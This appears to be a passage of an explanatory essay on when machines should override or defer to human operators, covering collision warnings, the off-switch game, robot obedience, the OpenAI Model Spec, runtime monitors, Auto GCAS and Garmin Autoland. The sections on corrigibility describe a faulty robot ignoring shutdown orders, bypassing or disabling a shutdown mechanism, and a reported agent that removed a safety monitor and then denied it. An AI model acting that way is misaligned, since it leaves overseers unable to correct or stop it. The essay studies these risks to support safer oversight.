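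| Hard limit | 81% | The driver can't change lanes until the limit lifts |

The hard limit prevents the most accidents, but it also does the most harm when the computer is wrong about the lane. For example, a driver whose lane is about to end might badly need the gap.

The computer may also predict a lane change when the driver doesn't intend to make one. Stiffening or disconnecting the steering wheel is then less of a nuisance than a warning, even though it is a stronger response, because drivers can hear a warning but can't feel the change in the wheel unless they try to turn it. This advantage disappears if the car also sounds an alert whenever it limits the steering.

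Inagaki and Sheridan doubt that any single threshold for an "unsafe" gap could satisfy all drivers, because drivers differ in skill and in how they perceive risk. Some apparent factual mistakes are therefore partly disagreements about how much risk to take.

### Why false activations can outnumber real ones

The figures of 66 and 94 per cent cover only cases in which there is a danger and the driver isn't responding, so they don't measure how often the car brakes for no reason. The model includes the chance of a false activation when the road is safe but leaves out how often the road is safe, and the number of false activations depends on both.

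Suppose danger with no response from the driver arises once in 100,000 checks, and the computer mistakes a safe road for a dangerous one once in 1,000. If the driver isn't braking at the time of any of these checks, 10 million of them would turn out like this:

| Situation | Number of checks | Times the car brakes |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | 100 | 94 |
| No danger | 9,999,900 | About 9,900 |

The car brakes about 105 times without reason for each time it brakes for a real danger, so the danger is real only about 0.9 per cent of the time it brakes.

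Even detecting every real danger would barely change this, because the computer would brake correctly 99 times instead of 94. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 1 in 100,000 would make correct and false braking about equally common. Real checks aren't independent, because a computer that misreads a metal bridge will probably misread it several times in a row. The example therefore overstates the number of separate incidents, but the effect of danger being rare remains.

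Warnings have the same problem. A driver who has heard a hundred pointless warnings will probably respond to fewer of the next hundred, but the model holds r fixed. If r fell from 0.7 to 0.3, warnings would prevent only 28 per cent of accidents.

### Weighing the cost of a mistake

Automatic braking with a ratio of 105 to 1 might still be acceptable if a false activation caused only a slight jolt and a real one saved a life. The rule below extends Inagaki and Sheridan's model by including how much harm each outcome causes, which they discuss but leave out of their formulas.

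Let p be the probability, given the evidence so far, that there is a danger the driver isn't responding to. Let C be the harm from a false activation and L the loss that acting would avoid. As before, r is the chance that a warning works. To keep the rule simple, we assume that acting always prevents the accident and that a false warning does no harm.

If the car acts, it causes a cost of C whenever there was no danger, which averages (1 − p) · C. If it only warns, it allows a loss of L whenever there is a danger and the warning fails, which averages p · (1 − r) · L. Acting is better when the second amount is larger than the first:

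p · (1 − r) · L > (1 − p) · C.

Rearranging gives the probability of danger above which the car should act:

p > C/(C + (1 − r) · L).

If a collision is 100 times as bad as a false activation and 70 per cent of drivers heed warnings, the threshold for braking is 1/(1 + 0.3 × 100), or 3.2 per cent. The chance of danger in the example above is 0.9 per cent, so the car should only warn. To justify braking, its designers would have to reduce the false-alarm rate from 1 in 1,000 to below about 1 in 3,500. But if a collision were 1,000 times as bad as a false activation, the threshold would be 0.3 per cent, and the car should brake even though it would be wrong 99 times out of 100.

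The threshold varies widely between situations. The costs in this table are invented too:

| Situation | C | L | r | Act if the probability of danger exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A car is closing in on a lorry, and the driver has time to respond | 1 | 100 | 0.7 | 3.2% |
| The same car, when the driver has no time left | 1 | 100 | 0 | 1.0% |
| A driver is changing lanes because their own lane is ending | 20 | 100 | 0.7 | 40% |
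| A surge may be pushing the tunnel robot into the lining | 1 | 500 | 0 | 0.2% |

The first two rows support warning early and braking late. If the computer's estimate of the chance of danger stays at 2 per cent, it should warn the driver first, then brake once the driver has no time to respond. Waiting to brake also lets the computer collect more information, which reduces false activations. Inagaki and Sheridan point out that a system that can only warn benefits less from waiting, because a later warning leaves the driver less time.

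In the tunnel, the operator fails the timing test, so r is 0 and the robot can only act or do nothing. Because a false activation spoils a photograph, while hitting the lining could wreck the robot, the robot should act even on very weak evidence.

The rule does not specify whose harm to count. If a car brakes for no reason, the person most likely to be harmed may be in the vehicle behind and may never have agreed to the system. A manufacturer that counted only the harm to its own customers would set the threshold too low. The rule also requires accurate probabilities. If a computer estimates a 5 per cent chance of danger when the true figure is 0.5 per cent, it will brake in many cases where it should only warn.

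### Which overrides drivers accept

Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai compared warnings with automatic action in driving-simulator experiments published in 2007 and 2008. The simulated computer never misjudged the traffic or the driver. Inagaki and Sheridan report that warnings were not effective enough when drivers disregarded them, for either braking or lane changes. Drivers readily accepted automatic braking but were more reluctant to accept a hard limit on lane changes, even though the limit prevented accidents better than a warning.

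False activations can't explain the reluctance, since there were none. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people accept a machine that does what they have failed to do, but resist one that stops them from doing what they want. This is plausible, but the two situations also differ in what the driver can see. A driver whose car brakes by itself can look up and see the stopped vehicle ahead, but one whose lane change is blocked may never see the car coming up from behind, so the override could seem arbitrary. Researchers could test this by showing the approaching car on a display when the steering stops responding.

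Inagaki and Sheridan's own remedy is to let drivers take authority back, as they can with a soft limit. With the invented figures above, a soft limit would prevent 69 per cent of dangerous lane changes, compared with 81 per cent for a hard limit. That loss of safety matters, but drivers who resent a hard limit may switch the whole system off if the car lets them.

Automatic braking is also easier to justify because almost nobody wants to hit the car in front, so the computer only has to be right about the facts. Many other overrides require it to be right about what the person wants as well.

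### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a machine that doesn't know exactly what a person wants would have a reason to let the person switch it off. A machine built to pursue a fixed goal can't achieve it once switched off, so it may have a reason to disable its off switch, even if nobody programmed it to preserve itself.

The game has two players, a robot and a person. The robot is considering an action that could be good or bad for the person. Its software is designed to choose whatever is best for the person, but it doesn't know how much the action is worth. It can act immediately without asking the person. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off.

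Suppose the tunnel robot could enter a side passage. Its software calculates a 0.6 probability that this would be worth +10 to the operator and a 0.4 probability that it would be worth −10. Acting immediately is worth

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

on average. If the robot waits for an operator who always decides correctly, it enters the passage only when that is a good idea, so waiting is worth

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

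The gain of 4 is the average harm that the operator prevents. Waiting for an operator who makes no mistakes is still better than acting, even when the robot is very confident. If the probability that entering is good is 0.99, acting has an expected value of 9.8 and waiting has one of 9.9.

Waiting is better because the operator's decision contains information. If the operator switches the robot off, entering the passage was probably a bad idea. If the operator pressed the switch at random half the time, waiting would be worth only 1, and the robot would do better to act. A robot will defer in this way only if it treats an interruption as evidence that its plan is bad. Programming it to expect interruptions as it might expect power cuts isn't enough.

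### When the person makes mistakes

Now suppose the operator makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e.

This exceeds 2, the value of acting immediately, as long as the operator is wrong less than 40 per cent of the time, which is also the robot's chance of being wrong if it acts. When a good action would help as much as a bad one would hurt, and the robot expects acting to do more good than harm, the decision should go to whichever is less likely to be wrong.

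The result changes when a bad action would do much more harm than a good one would do good:

| Probability that the action is good | Value if good | Value if bad | Average value of acting | Wait if the person errs less than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | +10 | −10 | 2 | 40% of the time |
| 0.95 | +10 | −10 | 9 | 5% of the time |
| 0.95 | +10 | −100 | 4.5 | 34% of the time |

In the last row, the robot is 95 per cent sure but should still wait for approval from an operator who is wrong a third of the time, because the operator would prevent enough disasters to outweigh many needless refusals.

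Sometimes a machine shouldn't defer to a person at all. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool by itself. It would be irresponsible to show the child an off switch, because the car's task is clear and a toddler could hardly recognise a driving fault, let alone know what to do about it.

The paper describes adults as making more mistakes when less is at stake. The probability that a person allows an action worth U is

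1/(1 + exp(−U/β)),

where β measures how unreliable the person is. If β is 10, the person allows an action worth +10 about 73 per cent of the time and one worth +50 about 99 per cent of the time.

If the robot's uncertainty about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting over the robot's best alternative is

σ² · g − |μ| · P.

Here g is the average rate at which the person's chance of allowing the action rises with the action's value, and P is the probability that the person reverses what the robot would have done alone. The first term is the benefit of the person's knowledge, and the second is the loss if the same reversals happened at random. With μ = 2 and β = 10, waiting is better than acting by about 1.1 if σ is 10, but worse by about 0.7 if σ is 3. The robot should therefore consult this moderately unreliable person only if it is uncertain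 enough itself.

Real mistakes may not fit the formula, which implies that people catch the worst actions most reliably. When Anthropic gave programmers a clearly dangerous command to approve, 86 per cent let it through. If the tunnel operator also let through 86 per cent of bad actions but never refused a good one, waiting would be worth about 2.6, hardly more than the 2 from acting immediately. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) shows, without assuming that the robot's beliefs are normally distributed or that human mistakes follow a particular pattern, that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. This makes the game more useful for analysing operators who approve requests out of habit.

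Making a robot as uncertain as possible about what its operator wants would leave it unable to pick sensible actions to propose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less useful, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

The game also makes deferring look easier than it is. In the game, asking takes no time, so the robot never loses a chance by waiting, but in a surge a tunnel robot would hit the lining before the operator answered. Switching off is always harmless in the game, which is true of a tunnel robot resting on the floor but not of a car in the fast lane. The person's decision is also the robot's only source of information about what the person wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that a robot with another source might have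 a reason to disable the switch, learn more and then decide for itself.

People may also know less than the robot about the situation. An operator with only a video picture might allow a manoeuvre that the robot's sonar shows is dangerous, or forbid one that it shows is safe. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) extends the game to players who see only part of the situation.

### What obedience costs

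In the off-switch game, the person makes a single decision. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that obeys every order with one that receives many orders and can learn from them what the person values.

Obedience can be measured as the probability that a robot follows an order, and the autonomy advantage as how much better the robot does, on average, than if it had always obeyed. A robot can gain this advantage only by sometimes disobeying, because obeying an order produces exactly what the person asked for.

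Suppose the tunnel operator picks the best route four times out of five, and a bad choice is worth 5 less than the best one on average. A robot that knew exactly what the operator valued would follow 80 per cent of the orders and replace the rest with better ones. Its autonomy advantage over an obedient robot, which would repeat all the operator's mistakes, would be 0.2 × 5 = 1 per order.

Milli and colleagues prove that, with a correct model of the person, the best robot never does worse on average than an obedient one. Always obeying is the best policy only if the person never gives a suboptimal order. In their simulations, the person chose among ten actions that differed in ten features the person might care about. The robot was quite obedient at first, then followed fewer orders as it learned the person's preferences. Its advantage over an obedient robot eventually grew larger with less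 rational people, because they make more mistakes to correct. The advantage also took longer to appear with them, because their orders are weaker evidence of what they want.

These results depend on the robot's model being right, and Milli and colleagues think it almost certainly won't be. The most dangerous mistake is to leave out something the person cares about. Suppose the robot's model includes only the speed of a survey and the sharpness of its pictures. It can make three passes:

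| Pass | Speed | Sharpness | Distance from fragile brickwork |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Low | Low | Moderate |
| B | Medium | Medium | Large |
| C | High | High | Small |

The operator orders pass B to protect the brickwork. But the robot's model includes only speed and sharpness, and C beats B on both, so the robot treats the order as a mistake and makes pass C. More orders of the same kind won't help, because nothing the robot can learn about speed and sharpness would make B the best choice. In the simulations, robots whose models lacked features disobeyed too often and could do worse than robots that always obeyed. Robots whose models had extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than they needed to, but still did better than robots that always obeyed. This suggests that designers should include too many features rather than too few.

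Milli and colleagues also propose a test for when a robot should distrust its own model. The robot obeys its first ten orders, say, and checks whether its model can explain each one separately. If too many orders, like the one for pass B, would be wrong under any preferences the model allows, the robot concludes that its model is missing something and keeps obeying. In simulations, this improved the results of robots whose models lacked features without harming the others.

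The test works only if the robot infers the person's preferences from orders in the right way. Milli and colleagues recommend choosing the preferences that best explain the orders (the maximum-likelihood estimate), without assuming beforehand what people usually want. A robot that does this is at least as likely to follow the first order as any other robot that infers preferences. It also makes the same choices if its designers misjudge how often the person makes mistakes, which helps because that rate is hard to measure.

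### When the robot's own software is faulty

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, raises a more serious objection. In the off-switch game, a robot has a reason to accept being switched off because the person's decision gives it information. But the robot interprets that decision with its own software. If the software is faulty, the robot may find no reason to obey in exactly the cases the off switch is meant for.

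Carey demonstrates this with a small calculation, adapted here to the tunnel. Continuing along the main tunnel is worth 1. Entering a side passage is worth 2 if the passage is clear and −50 if it contains a running pump intake. The two cases are equally likely, and only the operator knows which is true. There is a 10 per cent chance that a programmer has made a sign error, which leads the robot to value the intake at +54 instead of −50.

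A faulty robot is still unsure whether the passage contains an intake. But it expects either 2 or 54 from entering, and both are better than 1, so no order from the operator, even to shut down, can change its choice. The robot is faulty and the intake is present in 5 per cent of cases, which leads to an average loss of 0.05 × 50 = 2.5. The other 95 per cent of cases can bring in at most 0.95 × 2 = 1.9, so the company would do better to leave the robot in the van.

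Suppose the designers instead build in a shutdown command that the robot can't override. The operator orders the robot to stay in the main tunnel and shuts it down if it starts to enter the passage. A working robot earns 1 and a faulty one earns 0, for an average of 0.9.

This works only if the robot can't get around the command. If there were another route into the passage, out of reach of the shutdown signal, the faulty robot would take it. Designers might try to prevent this by rewarding the robot for being shut down. A large reward would make even a working robot try to shut itself down. A reward exactly equal to what the robot expects to lose would make it indifferent, but then a tiny advantage could determine what it does. For example, it might disable its shutdown receiver to save a little power.

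Carey also found a gap in the test that Milli and colleagues propose. Suppose a fault makes the robot treat "photograph the left wall" and "photograph the right wall" as the same action, and it always photographs the right wall. Whenever the operator orders a photograph of the left wall, the robot's model appears to predict the order perfectly. The robot passes the test, so it no longer obeys orders automatically and photographs the wrong wall from then on. If it confused shutting down with some other action in the same way, it could ignore shutdown commands permanently.

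Carey prefers a small, separate shutdown module that is simple enough for engineers to verify thoroughly. It should be able to override the rest of the machine even if the machine's goals and beliefs are wrong. The machine should also have no reason to remove or ignore the module, and a slight reason to keep it. Carey thinks such a design is feasible but doesn't provide one.

The objection seems right about software faults, because an off switch that works only when the rest of the software does is a weak safeguard. But a module that always obeys would also obey the toddler, so it wouldn't protect people from mistakes by the person holding the switch. In some machines, such as a car, the module would also have to do more than cut the power. It would need to bring the car to a safe stop, which takes sensors and steering, and would be much harder to verify than a switch.

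### Instructions as evidence of what people value

Companies that build language models have to decide how far a model may depart from its instructions. OpenAI describes how it wants its GPT models to behave in a public document, the Model Spec, which it revised in October 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need to go beyond their specific instructions and understand people's intentions and values, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. Instructions are then evidence of what people value, and a model may have other evidence too. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new part of the Spec on how models should use past conversations and memories to understand what people want.

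This resembles the robot that infers preferences from orders, but OpenAI's Model Spec gives a model much less freedom to act on its conclusions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes its warning that a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" would undermine human agency. Its example is a user who wants to send an angry email. The model can point out that the user might regret sending it, but it should not treat its prediction of what the user will eventually want as a decision the user has already made. This matches the option in the off-switch game where the robot proposes an action and waits for the person to respond.

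OpenAI's earlier *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives a reason that does not depend on how often people or models are wrong. If models used OpenAI's view of what is good for society to decide which instructions to obey, the company would be settling moral questions for all their users. A tunnel robot that misjudges its operator spoils one inspection, but a widely used model could impose the same judgement on millions of people.

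The Spec still contains both hard and soft limits. Users and developers can't override its rules against helping to make a bomb, for example. Most other rules are defaults. Users can change some, such as tone, by the way they write, but they can change others, such as objectivity, only with an explicit instruction. This requirement works rather like a stiff steering wheel, preventing accidental changes without blocking deliberate ones.

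Mowshowitz objects that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and don't show what a model should do in difficult cases. The angry email is fairly easy, since the user is there to respond. Suppose instead that a user goes to bed after telling a software agent to delete some old backups, and the agent finds that one may be the only copy of the company's accounts. The cost rule would favour keeping that file, because a false alarm would only take up disk space for a few more hours, while a wrong deletion could be permanent. The agent could delete the rest, explain what it had done and let the user decide in the morning.

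The Spec also requires models to support oversight, correction and attempts to shut them down. But OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the company had disclosed a troubling case in the week before the update, in which an agent took out a safety monitor and later denied it. A written rule could not have stopped that agent, which strengthens the case for a shutdown mechanism that the agent can't reach.

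## How automatic overrides are built and how they have performed

A shutdown mechanism that a faulty agent can't access is the least selective kind of automatic override. Most machines need a more selective one, which leaves the operator in control until a particular danger arises, deals with it and then returns control. Engineers have built such overrides into fighter jets, airliners and cars, with very uneven results.

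### The parts of an override

An override has five parts. For a guard that keeps the tunnel robot off the lining, they might look like this:

| Part | What the designers decide | The tunnel robot's guard |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | What evidence starts the override | The sonar predicts contact within 2 seconds |
| Action | What the machine then does | It thrusts away from the lining |
| Limit on its power | How hard, how far or how long it may act | Half thrust, for 3 seconds at most |
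| Means of cancelling | How the operator can stop it | Holding down a button on the stick |
| Return of control | When and how the operator gets the machine back | A tone sounds once the robot is half a metre clear |

Changing one part usually means changing another. Gentle thrust takes longer to stop the robot, so it needs an earlier trigger, which causes more false activations. Full thrust can be triggered later but does more harm if the sonar is wrong, so the operator needs a quick way to cancel it. If cancelling is too easy, though, a startled operator may do it by accident.

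### A simple monitor beside a complicated controller

Engineers can rarely prove that complicated control software will behave well in every situation, and they can never prove it of a person. Runtime assurance lets an unproven controller run the machine while a much simpler program, the monitor, checks its commands. The computer scientist Lui Sha helped popularise an early version, the Simplex architecture.

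Several times a second, the monitor predicts where the machine would be after following the latest command from the main controller or operator for one more cycle. It then checks whether a backup controller could still keep the machine safe from there. If it could, the command goes through; otherwise, the backup takes over and does something simple, such as braking or climbing. Engineers then have to verify only the monitor, the backup and the switch between them, however strangely the main controller behaves.

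The check has to look ahead because damage can become unavoidable before it happens. For example, if a car is 10 metres from a wall and heading towards it at motorway speed, no command can prevent the crash.

### The last safe moment to brake

A car that travels at speed v and can slow down at a rate b needs a distance of

v²/(2b)

to stop. At 20 metres per second (72 km/h) with 8 metres per second squared of braking, that is 400/16 = 25 metres. A monitor that guards against hitting a stationary lorry can therefore leave the driver alone until the lorry is 25 metres away, and must then brake as hard as it can.

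A real monitor would have to act sooner. If it checks ten times a second, the car travels 2 metres between checks, and if the brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond, the car travels another 4. The monitor would then have to trigger the brakes no later than about 31 metres out.

The guarantee also depends on the assumed braking rate. If a wet road limits braking to 5 metres per second squared, the car needs 40 metres to stop. If the monitor still waited until the lorry was 25 metres away before braking, the car would hit it at about 12 metres per second (44 km/h), even though the software worked as its engineers had proved it would. Always assuming a wet road would avoid this, but the car would then brake 15 metres too early on dry roads, and drivers would come to expect pointless braking.

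Even perfectly timed braking can seem too early to the driver. A car accelerating sideways at 5 metres per second squared takes about 0.9 seconds to move 2 metres across, and at this speed it travels about 18 metres forward in that time. A driver who means to swerve round the lorry therefore still has time to do so at 25 metres, and may think the sudden braking is a mistake.

### Picking the nearest safe command

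Switching to a backup at the last moment is abrupt. A safety filter makes smaller corrections by choosing, from all the commands that pass a safety test, the one nearest to the operator's. If u is the command the machine carries out and h is the operator's, the filter minimises

(u − h)², provided that u is safe.

For the car, one test uses the spare distance, S, which is the distance to the lorry minus the stopping distance. Suppose the filter lets S shrink by no more than its own size per second, so that 20 metres of spare distance may shrink at up to 20 metres per second. (Engineers call a quantity like S a control barrier function.) With 8 metres per second squared of braking available, the highest acceleration the filter allows at speed v works out as

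8S/v − 8.

At 20 metres per second, this has the following effect:

| Distance to the lorry | Spare distance | Highest acceleration allowed | If the driver accelerates at 1 m/s² | If the driver brakes at 5 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 m | 50 m | 12 m/s² | No change | No change |
| 45 m | 20 m | 0 | The car holds its speed | No change |
| 35 m | 10 m | −4 m/s² | The car brakes at 4 m/s² | No change |
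| 25 m | 0 | −8 m/s² | The car brakes at 8 m/s² | The car brakes at 8 m/s² |

A driver who is already braking sensibly at 35 metres notices nothing. For an inattentive driver, the filter brakes progressively harder instead of stopping the car suddenly. However, it intervenes about a second earlier than the switch would, when some attentive drivers intend to brake but have not yet started. Letting the spare distance shrink faster would reduce this interference but make the braking sharper.

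A filter also handles disagreement between the operator and the robot better than blending does. If the tunnel robot has to turn at least 7 degrees to clear a fallen beam and the operator steers 3 degrees left, the filter changes the heading to 7 degrees left, the nearest safe one. The robot then passes the beam on the side the operator chose, provided its sonar has detected the beam.

### Auto GCAS

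The best-documented automatic override takes control of fighter jets that are about to hit the ground. Pilots sometimes fly undamaged aircraft into terrain because they are disoriented or distracted, or because a tight turn has drained blood from their brains. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* cites US Air Force statistics in which such crashes account for 26 per cent of aircraft losses and 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths.

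Warnings had not eliminated ground collisions. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) point out in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* that warnings are prone to false alarms, that an unconscious pilot can't respond to them, and that a conscious pilot may misread them or fly the escape maneuver badly. Lockheed Martin, the Air Force Research Laboratory and NASA therefore developed the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which flies the maneuver itself.

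The FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System* describes an open-source version of the system, which consists of a monitor and an avoidance controller. The design is a form of runtime assurance in which the pilot is the unverified controller. The monitor predicts the aircraft's path and looks up the height of the ground beneath it in an onboard terrain database. When a collision is imminent, the avoidance controller rolls the wings level, then pulls up at 5 g, or five times normal gravity. It returns control to the pilot once the aircraft is on a safe path.

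The pull-up works much like the stop in front of the lorry. Of the 5 g, 1 g offsets gravity, which leaves 4 g, or about 39 metres per second squared, to stop the descent. A jet in a shallow dive, sinking at 100 metres per second, would lose 100²/(2 × 39), or roughly 130 metres, before levelling off. If it first took a second to roll upright, it would lose another 100 metres.

A single manoeuvre suits fighters because their engines are powerful enough for a steep climb. Slower aircraft with less thrust may be unable to climb over a ridge but can turn tightly, so the VAIL Project gives them at least three options: a straight climb and a climbing turn to either side.

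### Why preventing the crash comes last

Auto GCAS has three requirements, in order of priority. Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery* defines them roughly as follows:

| Priority | Requirement | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Do no harm | Never lose control of the aircraft, exceed its limits or the pilot's, or create a new danger |
| 2 | Do not interfere | Leave the pilot free to fly low, attack ground targets, dogfight and fly in close formation |
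| 3 | Prevent collisions | Manoeuvre automatically to avoid the ground |

The purpose of the system comes last, and this order determines what happens when the computer is unsure. If it can't confirm which way up the aircraft is, the system switches itself off, because a pull-up might fly the jet into the ground. The pilot is then no worse off than in an aircraft without the system. The VAIL Project defends the second requirement on practical grounds too, because pilots will turn off a system that constantly interferes and lose all its protection.

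To satisfy the second requirement, the engineers had to find out how late pilots start their own recoveries. Test pilots flew at terrain under various conditions, pulled up at the limit of their comfort, and rated their anxiety. The ratings helped the researchers identify recoveries that a pilot had started earlier or later than intended. Earlier attempts had defined a nuisance by height above the ground, but this one used the time left.

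Auto GCAS starts its recovery when the pilot has 1.5 seconds left to avoid the ground, according to Koltai, Ho and colleagues in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*. Billie Flynn, a Lockheed Martin test pilot, told Aviation Today that an alert pilot would have reacted by then, so the system can treat the lack of a reaction as an emergency. The pilots Koltai and colleagues interviewed agreed that the system never acted before they would have.

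As with braking for a stopped car, there is little doubt about what the person wants, and a pilot who has done nothing by that point has probably lost track of the ground. Waiting leaves a thin margin, because an aircraft sinking at 100 metres per second drops 150 metres in 1.5 seconds.

Flight tests ended in 2010 after 103 flights and 1,670 automatic pull-ups without a failure, according to Airman Magazine. If the pull-ups were independent, the failure rate would be below about 0.2 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. Tests on a few aircraft in planned conditions aren't really independent, but the record is still strong for a system that most pilots will need at most once.

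### Who may cancel the pull-up

Pilots wanted final authority over their aircraft, so the designers of the early test version let them override the automatic pull-up at any time. According to NLR, the Dutch aerospace centre, testing changed that view because a slight stick movement in the wrong direction could send the jet below its minimum safe height. In one kind of test, a 0.3-second override made the jet lose hundreds of feet.

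The team then locked the pilot out of roll and yaw during the recovery but let the pilot pull up harder, as far as the aircraft could go without stalling. Pilots can still cancel the recovery by pressing a paddle switch at the base of the stick or pushing the stick with 19 pounds of force.

This compromise is better than either full override or none, because the pilot can still end the override deliberately but can't easily spoil it by accident. A disoriented pilot may well roll the wrong way by instinct, but is less likely to hit a particular switch that way. Pulling harder is safe to allow because it helps the recovery.

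*Keeping the warfighter safe*, from Edwards Air Force Base, describes a related function for pilots who are awake but can't tell up from down. It lets them start an automatic recovery by hand, since cancelling doesn't help them.

Even so, pilots were slow to accept the system, and ASASI's aviation safety slides, *Distrust of Automation* (2021), describe "fierce resistance" from them. Koltai and colleagues heard that some decision makers believed good pilots don't crash and that hitting the ground "weeds out the weak". The programme's supporters responded by presenting Auto GCAS as an improvement in combat as well as safety.

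Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots and found that their main worry was false alarms. The pilots became much more accepting once the 1.5-second threshold had dealt with this problem. It also helped that the computer flew the same recovery pilots learn in training, and that two arrows on the pilot's display move toward each other as the system gets closer to acting. These pilots had helped test the system and knew its engineers, so pilots in ordinary squadrons may have been harder to persuade.

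Too much trust could also be dangerous. A pilot who believes that Auto GCAS will always work might fly lower or more aggressively, using the arrows to judge how close the ground is. Lyons and colleagues raise this possibility but don't measure how often it happens.

### How many pilots it has saved

Auto GCAS worked in the early 1990s, but the Air Force halted the programme. According to Airman Magazine, the pilot and physician Pete Mapes took up the question again in 2003 and found that the accident study he received lacked the flying hours needed to calculate accident rates. With the hours added, the study showed that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft occurred because pilots reacted too slowly or were incapacitated, not because of combat or mechanical faults. Mapes estimated that every dollar spent on the system would save 65 dollars' worth of aircraft.

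The Air Force began fitting the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System to F-16s in September 2014, and it saved two pilots within four months, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. In one later case, a student blacked out in a turn of more than 8 g and fell from an altitude of over three miles to below 4,400 feet. The instructor radioed the student to recover, with less than four seconds left before impact. The jet rolled upright and climbed by itself. In Lockheed Martin's account of what appears to be the same flight, the student woke during the recovery and pulled harder, which the system was designed to allow.

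By the latest count, the ground collision avoidance system has saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. The head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli arm gave these figures in December 2026 when announcing that Israel would buy the system, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). That is already more than the 10 pilots the Air Force had expected to save over the remaining life of its F-16s.

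A count of rescues can overstate a system's benefit, especially if it comes from the manufacturer, because some of the pilots might have recovered unaided. The number of crashes is a better test. The VAIL Project reports that since receiving Auto GCAS, the F-16 had gone more than eight years without the kind of crash the system is designed to prevent. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because such crashes used to cause a large share of F-16 deaths.

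Lockheed Martin planned to start fitting the system to F-35s in 2019, and Aviation Week reports that the US Navy will add it to its Super Hornet and Growler jets.

### Garmin Autoland's first emergency

Auto GCAS controls the aircraft for a few seconds, while Emergency Autoland, from the aircraft electronics maker Garmin, can fly the rest of the trip. Garmin developed it for small planes whose pilot has become unable to fly. The inspiration was a 1999 accident in which a Learjet lost cabin pressure and flew on for hours with an unresponsive crew before it crashed, killing all six people on board.

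A pilot or passenger can start Autoland with one button, or it can start itself. It keeps the plane level or climbs away from terrain while it picks an airport based on factors such as runway size, wind and rain. It then flies there, announces the emergency by radio, lands, brakes and shuts down the engines.

Garmin Autoland's first real emergency came on 20 December 2025. A Beechcraft King Air B200 with two pilots and no passengers suddenly lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet after leaving Aspen, Colorado. The pilots put on oxygen masks. The operator, Buffalo River Aviation, said in a statement carried by AIN's *Garmin Autoland Logs First In-service Activation* (2025) that the emergency systems engaged automatically when cabin pressure fell too low. Autoland chose Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver, broadcast that the pilot was incapacitated, and landed the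 plane safely.

The pilots were conscious throughout. The operator told The Air Current that they left Autoland on because of "the complexity of the specific situation" and were ready to take over if it malfunctioned. Ryan reports in *Garmin Autoland Activation Was Crew Decision* that the automatic radio messages had led to false early accounts that the pilots couldn't fly.

The mismatch arose from what triggered Autoland. Auto GCAS acts when the pilot has failed to pull up at a point where any alert pilot would have. On this flight, Autoland responded to low cabin pressure, which can make pilots pass out but doesn't show that they have. Waiting for proof would also be risky, since pilots short of oxygen may not realise they are losing their judgement. Starting early and letting a conscious pilot cancel seems reasonable, provided that pilots know when to cancel.

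Garmin and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) built the safety case for Autoland, Garmin's emergency landing system, on the assumption that nobody on board could fly. The Air Current reports that this let Garmin certify Autoland to a lower standard of reliability than an airliner's automatic landing system, which needs two or three copies of critical equipment. Garmin's Phil Straub said that a flight without a pilot able to fly has little chance of ending well, so even an imperfect system is a large improvement.

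The reasoning doesn't apply to a crew that can fly. If, for illustration, an automatic system landed safely 98 times in 100, it would save nearly everyone who would otherwise die when the pilot is unconscious. But if conscious pilots could land the same plane safely 999 times in 1,000, leaving the system on would raise crashes per 1,000 emergencies from 1 to 20. Garmin has not published Autoland's reliability, which may be far better than 98%, and a crew at risk of passing out is less reliable than usual. But nobody had shown that leaving Autoland on was safer.

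The pilots also had little to help them supervise Autoland. The flight manual supplement restricts its use to emergencies caused by incapacitation and doesn't mention that it can't abandon a landing. During the flight, one of the pilots was recorded saying that they could talk only on the emergency frequency. Someone else on the radio replied that using another frequency would require cancelling Autoland. The pilots therefore couldn't speak to the right controller without giving up the automatic landing.

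A commenter on Ryan's article, apparently a pilot, argued that the system should not have crossed high mountains with an unpressurised cabin when lower ground lay to the west. This is only one reader's reconstruction, but a conscious pilot might well have taken a different route.

Garmin told The Air Current that it would learn from the event, and the FAA opened an investigation. An obvious improvement would be to let conscious pilots take back the radio or choose another airport while Autoland keeps flying.

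### Hard limits at Airbus and soft limits at Boeing

Makers of large airliners have been more reluctant to let a computer take over near the ground. In 2018, Boeing told Aviation Today that it saw no benefit in an airliner version of Auto GCAS and that its philosophy was for the pilot "to remain in full control" during a pull-up or when avoiding another aircraft. When two aircraft are at risk of colliding, the collision alert may contradict an air traffic controller. Airbus had looked into such a system but wasn't pursuing it.

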